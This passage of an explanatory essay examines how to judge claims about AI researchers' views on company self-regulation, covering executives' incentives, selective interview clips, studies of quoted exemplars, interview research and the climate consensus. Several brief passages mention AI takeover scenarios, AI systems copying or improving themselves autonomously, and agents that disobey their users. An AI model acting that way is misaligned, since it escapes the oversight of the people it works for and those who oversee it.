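LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion from Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and others at a $3.5 billion valuation. LeCun would lose a lot if language models made that alternative unnecessary. But he held this opinion for years at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so the belief probably led to the company rather than the reverse. One could defend Amodei in the same way, since he worked on AI safety before helping to found a company that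 markets itself on safety.

LeCun's track record on this subject is mixed at best. In a 2022 podcast he predicted that models trained only on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. One missed prediction is limited evidence, but two newer statements can be compared with events before long. In June 2026 LeCun said that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" in the following year, borrowing Amodei's phrase for AI that outdoes human experts. In September Coxon said that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already". LeCun took the greater risk of being proved wrong, because Coxon's "could" allows for either outcome.

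### What company heads proposed in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted outsiders to test these models before release. Axios compared the existing institutions that the plans were patterned on.

| Author | Model | Who would decide | Type of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The FAA | A federal agency that could block a release from its first day | Government regulation |
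| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews at first and perhaps compulsory ones later | Close to self-regulation at first, co-regulation later |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies | Depends on whether states enforce its decisions |

The claim that "AI chiefs agree on regulation" is therefore true of the testing but misleading about who would enforce it. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the three run competing companies with similar interests and had read one another's proposals.

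Other executives saw no need for new laws. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said companies should not release unsafe products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that customers don't want agents that disobey them and that companies fear being sued. He said Meta had delayed its agent Muse from April to September to make it safe. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, also thought that liability and the market would be enough, according to The Straits Times.

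These incentives are real but have gaps. Customers will abandon an agent that ignores instructions, but an agent that follows them is also useful to criminals. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Huang also sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so his view isn't surprising.

Critics of the first group include people who want much stricter regulation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, Michael Hiltzik argues that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they design it. For example, OpenAI proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main federal overseer. The center is part of an agency whose consortium on AI standards includes virtually every AI company. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, objects that executives talk as if no law applied to them,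 although product liability and other long-standing laws already do. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ng and Hiltzik disagree about whether to regulate, but both suspect large companies of seeking rules that suit them. Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement between allies, but economists have long had this suspicion, so both men could have learned it from them instead of reaching it independently.

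### For or against the speaker's interest

A chief executive's request for regulation can go against the company's interests, serve them, or do both. The agency Amodei proposed could block an Anthropic product just before the company goes public. But large developers already have the lawyers and security teams needed for certification, which smaller rivals lack, and a single federal system would spare them fifty sets of state rules. The US government had also intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, and predictable rules may be better for business than improvised ones. Warnings about danger can also help sell a product by making it seem powerful.

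The argument that "even the companies want regulation" can be strong if the rule would hurt the companies and very weak if it would help them, because an executive who doesn't believe in a rule is more likely to ask for it when the company would benefit. As an invented example, suppose an executive who believes a rule is necessary for safety has an 80% chance of asking for it. One who doesn't believe in it might have a 10% chance of asking if the rule would hurt the company and a 60% chance if it would help. Hearing the request then multiplies the odds that the executive is sincere by 8 in the first case and by about 1.3 in the second. A listener who started from even odds should be 89% confident of the executive's sincerity in the first case and 57% confident in the second.

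Several observations would help to tell the two cases apart.

It helps to check whether the company supports rules that somebody else wrote. An executive who sincerely wants outside scrutiny has little reason to object to Ro Khanna's proposal that the accord's auditors report to a federal agency. Opposition to a single bill is weaker evidence of insincerity, since OpenAI could honestly oppose California's SB 1047 and prefer a federal law.

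One test of a statement supporting regulation is how strong a regulator the company asks for. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Hiltzik points out that this agency was short of money and overworked, while the obvious alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. By this test, Amodei's proposal looks riskier for his own company than OpenAI's does for OpenAI, because an agency that can block releases from its first day of operation is a serious threat to a company planning one.

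It helps to compare a call for regulation with what the company does before any law requires it. Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and that demanding regulation as a condition would look like blackmail. This criticism is fair for some measures but not for others. A company can let an independent evaluator into its offices now without losing much to its competitors, and Altman said that there was no need to wait for legislation to begin such work, so a company that asks for compulsory evaluators but admits none invites suspicion. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, so it may be sincere in asking for a compulsory slowdown even if it keeps going in the meantime.

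All three plans target a small class of very capable models, so the companies asking for them would be the first to bear the cost. This is evidence against the theory that they merely want to burden start-ups, but it is weaker evidence if a start-up would have to pass the same tests as soon as it caught up.

It also matters whether the speaker held the view before it was profitable. Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, so that remark is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back xAI's competitors. His support for the six-month pause in March 2023 is easier to explain that way, because he was starting xAI at about the same time and was well behind those competitors.

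## What interviews and quoted clips can show

A film in which ten researchers all reject self-regulation shows very little about how many of their colleagues agree, even if it makes a strong impression. The film-maker may have interviewed a dozen researchers to find those ten, or a hundred, and viewers usually can't tell which. Interviews are much better at showing why researchers hold an opinion, and a single genuine interview can refute the claim that nobody in the field holds it.

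### From invitation to clip

Suppose a film-maker wants to know whether AI researchers trust companies to regulate themselves. She writes to 300 of them, and 100 agree to talk. She interviews each for 45 minutes and records 75 hours of footage. She then uses ten 15-second clips in the film, so viewers see two and a half minutes of the interviews, or 1/1,800 of what she recorded.

At every stage of selection, researchers' opinions can affect which people and remarks are included. An interviewer will probably write first to researchers she has seen in the news, some of whom were there because they had said something alarming. Researchers with strong views may also be more willing to be interviewed, just as they may be more willing to answer a survey.

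Few film-makers publish these details, but academic interviewers often do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to talk about AI systems that do AI research, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. They found eight through conference workshops and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations.

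Wording matters in interviews as it does in surveys. A question like "Can we let AI companies mark their own homework?" encourages people to say no. Field and colleagues published their questions, so readers can look for such effects. In one optional question, they described a treaty that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, and asked whether this was good or bad and what could go wrong. Even a researcher who likes the treaty will list some drawbacks when asked what could go wrong.

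People may also speak differently on camera. Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous by default and let them review their quotes before publication. An engineer who appears on film under her own name knows her employer may watch it, and may choose her words more carefully. But readers of an anonymous quote can't check what the speaker has said elsewhere or what she stands to gain.

The editor then decides what to keep. A former researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that "red lines" are "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. By keeping only half of the researcher's quote, an editor could make him or her sound like either an opponent or a supporter of red lines. The same is true of another participant's answer, that red lines could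 hold back useful work if governments set them too early and would be useless if they came too late.

### What ten unanimous clips are worth

If the ten researchers were a random sample, their agreement would be good evidence that most researchers oppose self-regulation. When a share *p* of a large population opposes it, the chance that ten randomly chosen members all oppose it is *p*¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 74%. With a smaller share, the chance would be below 5%, so the true share would probably be above 74%.

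If 90% of researchers oppose self-regulation, ten chosen at random will all oppose it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If only 30% oppose it, this will happen in about one in 169,000 samples (0.3¹⁰). Unanimous opposition is therefore about 59,000 times (3¹⁰) as likely in the first case.

This changes if someone chooses which clips to show. Suppose the film-maker interviews randomly chosen researchers and, if she finds at least ten opponents of self-regulation, shows ten of them. The table gives her chance of finding ten.

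| Interviews she holds | Chance of finding ten opponents if 90% oppose | Chance if 30% oppose | How many times likelier if 90% oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.0006% | 59,049 |
| 12 | 89% | 0.02% | About 4,300 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 4.8% | About 21 |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 41% | About 2.4 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1.0 |

With 20 interviews, the clips would still be decent evidence of widespread opposition. With 100, they wouldn't help a viewer decide whether 90% or 30% of researchers oppose self-regulation, because the film-maker would almost certainly find ten opponents either way. The clips would only rule out very small shares. If 10% of researchers were opposed, she would have about a 55% chance of finding at least ten opponents in 100 interviews, and if 5.5% were, she would have about a 5% chance.

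The number of interviews therefore matters more than almost anything the ten people say, but viewers rarely learn it. Even a slight suspicion that someone picked the clips removes most of their value as evidence. Say a viewer is 90% sure that the ten are a random sample, but thinks there is a 10% chance that someone chose them from a large pool because they oppose self-regulation. If 90% of researchers oppose self-regulation, the probability of seeing ten opponents is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 1, or about 41%. If 30% oppose it, the probability is about 10%, almost entirely because the clips may have been picked. Seeing ten opponents is then only about four times as likely under the higher figure, compared with 59,049 times if the sample were certain to be random.

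A hundred unanimous clips would be even weaker evidence for this viewer than a few. Even if 90% of researchers held the opinion, a hundred chosen at random would almost never all agree, so the viewer should conclude that someone selected the clips.

These calculations favour the film-maker by assuming that her interviewees were a random sample of researchers. If she found them through friends or news reports, ten interviewees who all agreed could mislead viewers even if she showed every interview she recorded.

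### How quoted individuals affect an audience

Experiments on news reports suggest that viewers would probably find it hard to ignore the clips when estimating what researchers think. Communication scholars use the term "exemplars" for individuals quoted as examples of a wider opinion. Those whom reporters stop in the street are also called "vox pops".

Ross and Dumitrescu, in *‘Vox Twitterati’*, describe the best-known experiments. In 1994 Brosius and Bathelt gave people radio and print reports that quoted members of the public. In some versions supporters of a position outnumbered opponents three to one, and in others the ratio was reversed. The reports also summarized public opinion, with phrases such as "a large majority" or "a small minority". When participants estimated public opinion, they relied more on the people quoted than on the summary.

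*Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?* (Scherr, Müller and Fast, 2013) reports that the effect ranged from *d* = 0.49 to *d* = 1.09 across the topics that Brosius and Bathelt used. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

*Vox Pop & Polls* (Daschmann, 2000) tested the effect of actual poll results, which are more precise than a phrase like "a large majority", using newspaper reports on a German election campaign that also quoted voters. According to Ross and Dumitrescu, the quotes affected readers' estimates of the parties' support much more than the polls did.

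The false impression left by one-sided examples can last. In *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues*, Zillmann and colleagues (1996) gave readers a report about the minority of American family farms that were in trouble. Some readers saw only stories of failing farms, while others saw failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Those who read only about failures gave the least accurate estimates, even when the report included correct statistics, and the error persisted a week or two later.

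#### Warnings about unrepresentative clips

One remedy is to tell viewers that the people in the clips are not representative. Beckers (2019), in *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters*, tested this on 2,175 members of a Flemish online panel. Each watched one of 12 invented television news items, about a minute long, on whether the government should spend money on roads or on cycle highways. The items had a real newsreader and the broadcaster's usual design. Each item showed four passers-by who all took the same side.

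Participants then estimated what most Flemish people preferred, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant a stronger preference for roads. The average was 4.98 among those who had seen four supporters of roads and 4.04 among those who had seen four supporters of cycling. The two groups' own preferences differed in the same direction, by about half a point.

In some versions the reporter introduced the interviews as a "non-representative survey" of a few random people. The warning made no significant difference. About three quarters of those who saw it in a pre-test remembered it, so people had not simply missed it. The word "random" may have weakened the warning, since viewers would want a random sample. A blunter warning, such as "We chose these four because they agree", might work better.

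Beckers also compared opinions with personal experiences. When the passers-by said what the government should do, the two groups' estimates of public opinion differed by 1.17 points. When they described a personal experience, such as falling off a bicycle because of a hole in the path, the difference was 0.72. If the same holds for AI, a clip of an engineer saying that companies can't regulate themselves will do more to change viewers' idea of what researchers think than a clip of an engineer describing a safety test that her company skipped, though the account of the skipped test is much better evidence about self-regulation.

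#### Do these findings apply to AI researchers?

None of these experiments used clips of AI researchers, and some findings suggest that such clips would have a different effect. Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave (2012), in *Effects of popular exemplars in television news*, found that interviews with ordinary people changed viewers' opinions of an issue more than interviews with experts did, possibly because viewers identify more easily with ordinary people.

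But a viewer can resist a professor's argument and still come away with a false idea of what professors think. In *The role of similarity in exemplification effects*, Peter and Zerback (2017) argue that quoted people most influence estimates of a group's opinion when they resemble that group. Ross and Dumitrescu found something similar when they added five tweets to an online news article, four on one side and one on the other. In three of four comparisons, the tweets changed readers' estimates of Twitter users' opinion more than their estimates of the general public's. Clips of AI researchers should therefore have most effect on what viewers believe about AI researchers, which is the subject of dispute.

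The same experiments suggest that favorable clips have more influence when viewers know little about the subject, while unfavorable clips have less. Four favorable tweets raised estimates of public support by 1.20 points on a five-point scale for a local road project that 98% of participants had never heard of, but by only 0.25 points for a well-known health policy. Unfavorable tweets lowered the estimates by 0.54 points for the road and 0.91 for the health policy. Ross and Dumitrescu suspect that tweets have the most effect when they contradict what readers would otherwise have assumed.

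Statistics can sometimes influence readers more than the arguments in a news report. In *Thinking of Others*, Zerback, Koch and Krämer (2015) showed 1,351 people a newspaper report about extending a railway near Cologne. Some versions included a poll, shown with a chart, in which 74% of residents opposed the plan. The poll strongly affected readers' estimates of local opinion, while arguments for or against the railway directly affected those estimates only when there was no poll. The arguments didn't come from quoted people, so the experiment doesn't contradict Daschmann's, but it does suggest that readers notice a clear number in a chart.

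A film-maker who wants to avoid misleading viewers about researchers should therefore show such a number, if one exists, and choose clips in roughly the same proportions. For example, if a sound survey found that 60% of researchers distrusted companies, six of ten clips could come from researchers who do. Zillmann and colleagues' farm experiment supports choosing clips this way more than it supports adding a caption.

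### Interview studies that explain their selection

Interviews with a few dozen people can't measure opinion across a field, but good researchers explain how they chose the people they interviewed. After its 2024 survey of American AI experts, Pew Research Center interviewed 30 of the respondents. It wanted to hear from experts of different races, ethnicities and genders, partly because too few Black and Hispanic experts had answered the survey for Pew to report their results separately. Pew warns that the 30 do not represent any demographic group or AI experts as a whole, and says it lightly edited the quotes.

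For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists on behalf of FAR AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. McLean looked for senior people with a range of opinions and backgrounds, but also for people who were easy to reach. All 17 took the idea that AI might destroy humanity's future at least somewhat seriously.

| Study | Interviews and dates | How the interviewers found people | Who was missing or scarce |
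|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 30, October–November 2024 | From respondents to its survey | Anyone who had not answered the survey |
| Field and colleagues | 25, August–September 2025 | Papers, workshops, contacts and recommendations | Researchers with no interest in automating AI research |
| McLean | 17, March 2023–February 2024 | Seniority, variety and ease of contact | Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people who dismiss the danger |

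#### Disagreement among safety specialists

McLean found AI safety specialists more divided on important questions than outsiders might infer. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the familiar story that an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. When McLean asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, some said its support for the leading AI companies had encouraged a race, and others said its campaign for a pause in AI development was unhelpful.

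A newspaper might call all these specialists "AI safety experts", but the first group's complaint suggests distrust of companies, while the second group's suggests doubts about a popular demand among the companies' critics. One person could make both complaints. On self-regulation itself, Adam Gleave, one of the participants, called it an open question whether "a reasonably careful AI company is enough to prevent a takeover", so a clip of his answer would not give a yes or a no.

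McLean warns that if seven people express a view, the other ten don't necessarily reject it, because the subject may not have come up. The same caution applies to all studies of this kind. McLean's interviews leave eight people's positions on an AI takeover unclear. McLean also admits inferring some answers "from the vibe of the conversation" for a chart of how many major breakthroughs participants expected before AI reaches human level.

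#### What researchers said about governing automated research

Field and colleagues come closer to self-regulation, because they asked how companies and governments should respond when AI systems start to do AI research. Of the 25 participants, 20 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. That figure is less startling than it would be in a random sample, because the team had searched for people who wrote about the subject. Ten other participants came through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers. The team says it makes no definite claim about any consensus.

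Participants were split on red lines. Critics doubted that anyone could define a suitable limit or check that companies respected it, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. One critic wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" instead of fixed limits. This is also a form of government regulation, so opposing red lines does not necessarily mean supporting self-regulation.

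According to the paper's summary, almost all participants favored measures based on transparency. The detailed results give no count for this, but they do report that five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, often without being asked about it directly. Both statements can be true, because someone can favor both transparency and red lines. Transparency can also be voluntary or compulsory, so even a precise count of its supporters would not show how many wanted a law.

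Another result depends heavily on how the answers are sorted. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves. A chart in the same paper covers the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on deployment, and it shows only half of them expecting companies to keep such systems internal. Six had more complicated views, and four expected public release. The difference may come partly from the word "increasingly" and partly from the method, because Field worked out the themes alone from the transcripts, while the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants for the charts.

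Only three of the 25 participants mentioned the pressure on companies to put commercial advantage ahead of safety, which critics of self-regulation consider their main argument. None of the standard questions was directly about this pressure, and by McLean's rule the other 22 may agree with the three who mentioned it.

The two studies also overlap. David Krueger, who supervised the study of automated research, was one of McLean's 17 participants. This is not a flaw in either study, but it means they draw partly on the same small community and are not independent samples of opinion.

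### Choosing people because they are prominent

Filmmakers and journalists often choose researchers because they are famous. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, includes interviews with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, as well as researchers and critics. Roher, who was about to become a father, asked many of them whether this was a good time to have a child.

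The film includes interviewees who disagree with each other. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices*, a report on a campus screening in May, contrasts one who thought there had never been a better time with another who called AI "the last mistake humans will ever get to make." Four Dartmouth professors who discussed the film afterwards agreed that it brought in diverse voices but thought it amplified hype that benefits AI companies.

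Interviewing people with different views keeps viewers from thinking that everyone agrees, but it can't show them how common each view is. A director who gives optimists and pessimists half an hour each will make the field look evenly divided, whether the real split is 50 to 50 or 90 to 10. Chief executives are also an unusual sample of any field, since there are only a few of them and they have far more at stake in how the public sees their companies than most researchers do.

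The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international ban on frontier AI development, has already used the film as evidence in the policy debate. In a guide for viewers, it says its position is "in line with many of the experts in the film", but it doesn't say how many. Even if it had counted them and found that half wanted a ban, that share would depend on whom Roher and Tyrell had invited and kept in the film.

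The guide also quotes an exchange in which Roher asked Altman what steps "the head honchos" would take to focus on safety. Altman replied that a company studies and tests a new model carefully, releases it gradually, and takes the next step if it turns out to be safe. Roher had asked about company leaders, so Altman had little reason to bring up governments. Without that context, the clip can look like a defence of self-regulation, because Altman describes companies checking their own products. He later proposed an international certification forum, which nobody could have guessed from this answer.

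An older example is the blogger Scott Alexander's 2015 list of AI researchers worried about the risks of advanced AI. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes his criteria. The people on the list had to work on AI and be highly prestigious, for example as full professors with many widely cited papers. They also had to have made "multiple strong statements" supporting the view that very powerful AI might come soon or be extremely dangerous.

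Alexander thus chose people for their opinion and said so. This was a reasonable way to show anyone who thought that only outsiders worried that some eminent researchers did too. News coverage at the time concentrated on worried public figures such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, none of whom was an AI researcher.

The list can't show how common the worry was. Suppose 500 researchers were prestigious enough to qualify. A diligent writer could list 20 who shared the worry whether 4% of them did (20 people) or 40% did (200 people).

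Krakovna's article, which appeared on the Future of Life Institute's website, nevertheless ends by saying that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good." This summarised a comparison in which Alexander found that worried researchers and sceptics made surprisingly similar recommendations. Both thought that a few talented people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. But the comparison covered only what some prominent people had said. Whether or not the claim about researchers in general was true in 2015, it needed a survey to support it.

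### What interviews do well

In interviews, researchers can give reasons that no questionnaire would have listed. If a share *s* of researchers would mention a reason, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees mentions it is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a reason that one researcher in ten would give, the chance is 83% with 17 interviews, 93% with 25 and 96% with 30. A few dozen interviews are therefore enough to discover most of the common reasons for an opinion, but too few to measure how common each one is.

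This only works if the people who would give the reason have a chance of taking part. McLean approached staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several participants criticised, but none was available. Interviewing another 17 people from the same circles might have produced more criticism of the institute but still no response from its staff.

The reasons people give in interviews can help explain differences that surveys only measure. Pew found university experts much less confident in companies than experts at private firms. Field and colleagues found a related divide, with academics more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than researchers at frontier developers. They asked people about this difference. A former frontier researcher thought that those inside the companies had seen first-hand how fast AI improved. Others said that firm believers tend to leave universities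 for these companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. One academic said that colleagues who raised the subject risked ridicule.

These explanations are about expectations of rapid progress, not trust in companies, and the people who gave them may be wrong about their own motives. But a survey team could now turn each explanation into a question, such as whether people expected rapid progress before they joined a company.

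Interviews also show how people understand a question. When McLean asked about "human-level AI", participants often objected to the definition and answered a question they found more interesting. Someone planning a survey on self-regulation could learn from ten interviews whether researchers think the term includes legally required audits.

An interviewer can also use follow-up questions to separate opinions that are hard to tell apart in a short clip. If a researcher says that companies can't regulate themselves, the interviewer can ask whether she would object to company rules if a government enforced them.

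Like a signature on an open letter, a single interview can disprove a universal claim. A current frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that company leaders had themselves raised worries about the dangers of automated research and encouraged staff to think about them. If the researcher was telling the truth, this disproves the claim that nobody at the leading companies takes those dangers seriously, even if Field and colleagues chose the quote from a thousand interviews. The quote doesn't show that the leaders act on their worries, or that other companies are similar.

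## What would count as a consensus

Scientists' agreement that people are warming the planet is probably the best-measured consensus on any politically disputed question. Researchers have measured it by reading papers, surveying scientists and writing joint assessments, and all three methods found very wide agreement. None of these methods is easy to apply to self-regulation. The climate consensus is also about what causes warming, not about which laws to pass.

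### How researchers measured agreement on climate change

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published a review of the abstracts of 928 scientific papers. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against human-caused climate change, 75% of the abstracts accepted the view that people are causing global warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

Much of that acceptance was implicit. Oreskes assumed that a paper about the effects of climate change, or about ways to cut emissions, accepted the usual view of its cause. Critics said that this overstated the agreement. A team led by John Cook later classified nearly the same abstracts by a stricter rule and counted only 28% as endorsing the view, but found none that rejected it.

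The same team's main study, from 2013, covered 11,944 abstracts and produced the famous 97% figure. Of these abstracts, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. The 97% is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 that remain when those with no position are left out. Leaving them out is reasonable if scientists rarely bother to state what everyone in their field accepts. To check, the team asked scientists to classify their own papers based on the full text, and 14% replied. The share of their papers with no position was lower, at 35.5%, and 97% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming.

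The economist Richard Tol objected in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) that the sample was unrepresentative and full of irrelevant papers, and that the data were poor. Cook's team answered in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) that Tol's slightly lower figure came from a calculation error, which added about 300 nonexistent papers rejecting human-caused warming. Tol had still agreed that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human-caused warming.

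A later criticism seems fairer. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) points out that Cook's team did not explain how it kept the raters classifying the abstracts independent of each other. The raters were volunteers from Skeptical Science who accepted the consensus themselves, and the two assigned to each abstract initially disagreed about its position a third of the time.

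For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a survey, and 3,146 (31%) answered. Of these, 82% said human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Among those who specialised in climate science and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change, 75 of 77 (97.4%) said so.

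The higher figure rests on 77 people. The wording is also weak, because someone who attributes a fifth of the warming to people could call that significant. The survey shows most clearly that the people who knew most about the subject agreed more than Earth scientists in general did.

The third method is the assessment report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, publishes one every few years. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the process. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers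 line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

The main criticism of the IPCC is that seeking agreement leads it to emphasize expected outcomes, which are easiest to agree on, over extreme ones. That would be a serious fault in a similar report on AI, because Bommasani sees the most disagreement among AI experts about extreme risks.

### The Oregon Petition

From 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, collected signatures from Americans with science degrees for a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The petition stated that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. By the organisers' count, 31,487 people signed, 9,029 of them with doctorates. Opponents of climate policy have often cited the number as proof that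 scientists are divided.

A bachelor's degree in a scientific subject was enough to sign the petition, and very roughly ten million Americans had one. If 97% of them had accepted human-caused warming, the other 3% would have been 300,000 people, nearly ten times as many as signed. The organisers classed only 39 of the signers as climatologists. The petition was therefore compatible with nearly all specialists accepting human-caused warming, as the survey of Earth scientists found they did.

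The petition's wording is also a problem, because a scientist who thought people were warming the planet, but not catastrophically, could both sign it and answer yes to Doran and Zimmerman's question.

The climate petition shows only that a long list of names can't establish that a field is divided, and thousands of signatures on an open letter about AI can't establish consensus either. In the climate case, surveys and reviews of papers were available to show whether scientists agreed.

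### Where the comparison with climate fails

Whether companies' own rules are enough depends partly on how much risk a person will accept, unlike whether people are warming the planet, which is a question of fact. Two researchers could agree that a law requiring audits would halve the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack and delay useful medical software by six months, yet one could support the law and the other oppose it. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about self-regulation, so more research might never settle their disagreement.

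Oreskes made the same distinction in 2004, writing that scientists agreed that human-caused climate change was real but that what to do about it was still an open question. "Governments should regulate AI" is much more like "governments should tax carbon" than "carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere".

The specialists are also harder to identify. Doran and Zimmerman could identify the scientists closest to their question by what they published. The people closest to the question of self-regulation may be scholars who study how industries police themselves, or former inspectors, rather than AI researchers. A survey of AI researchers therefore can't produce the equivalent of the 97.4%.

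Reviewing papers would work even worse. Most papers on AI methods never mention regulation, and Oreskes's assumption about silent papers has no good counterpart here. For example, a paper proposing a better way to audit models would be useful both to a company that audits itself and to an agency that enforces a law.

Researchers could reach a consensus on the factual parts of the dispute, such as whether a company has kept its published commitments, or whether safety testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release a model.

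### When agreement is evidence

Experts can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium that was responsible, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. The philosopher Boaz Miller uses this case in *When is consensus knowledge based?* to ask when outsiders who can't check a claim may infer that it is true from experts' agreement.

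Miller answers that they may do so when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. But the experts may instead have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a broken watch, or they may share a bias, or they may have decided to speak with one voice for other reasons. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They did this partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and partly because they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

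Three conditions help to rule these explanations out, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Social calibration: the experts mean the same thing by the claim and accept the same standards of evidence.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. Social diversity: the people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

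A consensus does not require unanimity. If each of 100 experts has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but a 99% chance that at least 90 do.

Views on self-regulation fall well short of the first condition. Researchers can mean several things by "Companies can't regulate themselves", and they have no agreed standard for deciding whether self-regulation has worked. They may find few disasters but several broken promises, so their verdict may depend on which they look for. Miller illustrates the problem with a 1994 United Nations conference on population, whose members apparently reached agreement by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation.

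How well they meet the second condition depends on the claim. Several kinds of evidence support the modest claim that competition makes costly voluntary promises hard to keep: economic reasoning, the testimony of executives, and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. The evidence is mixed for the much stronger claim that industry oversight can't work. Boeing is evidence for it and the nuclear industry's inspections are some evidence against it, but both operated under a federal regulator, so neither tests industry oversight on its own.

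Miller illustrates the third condition with an imaginary consensus that secondhand smoke is harmless. Studies of several kinds support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund them all, so the consensus loses its value as evidence. Confidence in AI companies would be suspect in the same way if it were common only among their employees. So would rejection of self-regulation if it were common only among people who went into AI safety because they were already worried. In Pew's 2024 survey, university experts had much less confidence in companies than experts at private firms did, so the two groups don't yet share a view that could be tested for diversity.

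If most staff at frontier developers, most academics and most researchers outside the United States agreed that a particular rule needed legal force, it would be hard to explain their agreement as loyalty or fashion.

If an agreement fails Miller's conditions, it gives an outsider no extra reason to believe the claim. The claim may still be true, but the outsider has to look at the arguments instead.

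Miller also distinguishes consensus from a high percentage in a poll. A group has a consensus, in this sense, when its members are jointly committed to treating a claim as the group's position, even if not all of them privately believe it. People who tick the same box in a survey have made no such commitment. A survey can measure how many researchers agree, but a body that wants to speak for the field needs a process in which researchers discuss the question and accept the outcome.

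### What the international panels say

AI has two international assessments that resemble the IPCC's, and neither takes a position on whether companies should regulate themselves.

The older one is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and its advisory panel endorses no regulatory approach. It also doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so the number of experts involved doesn't show how many agree with any particular statement in it.

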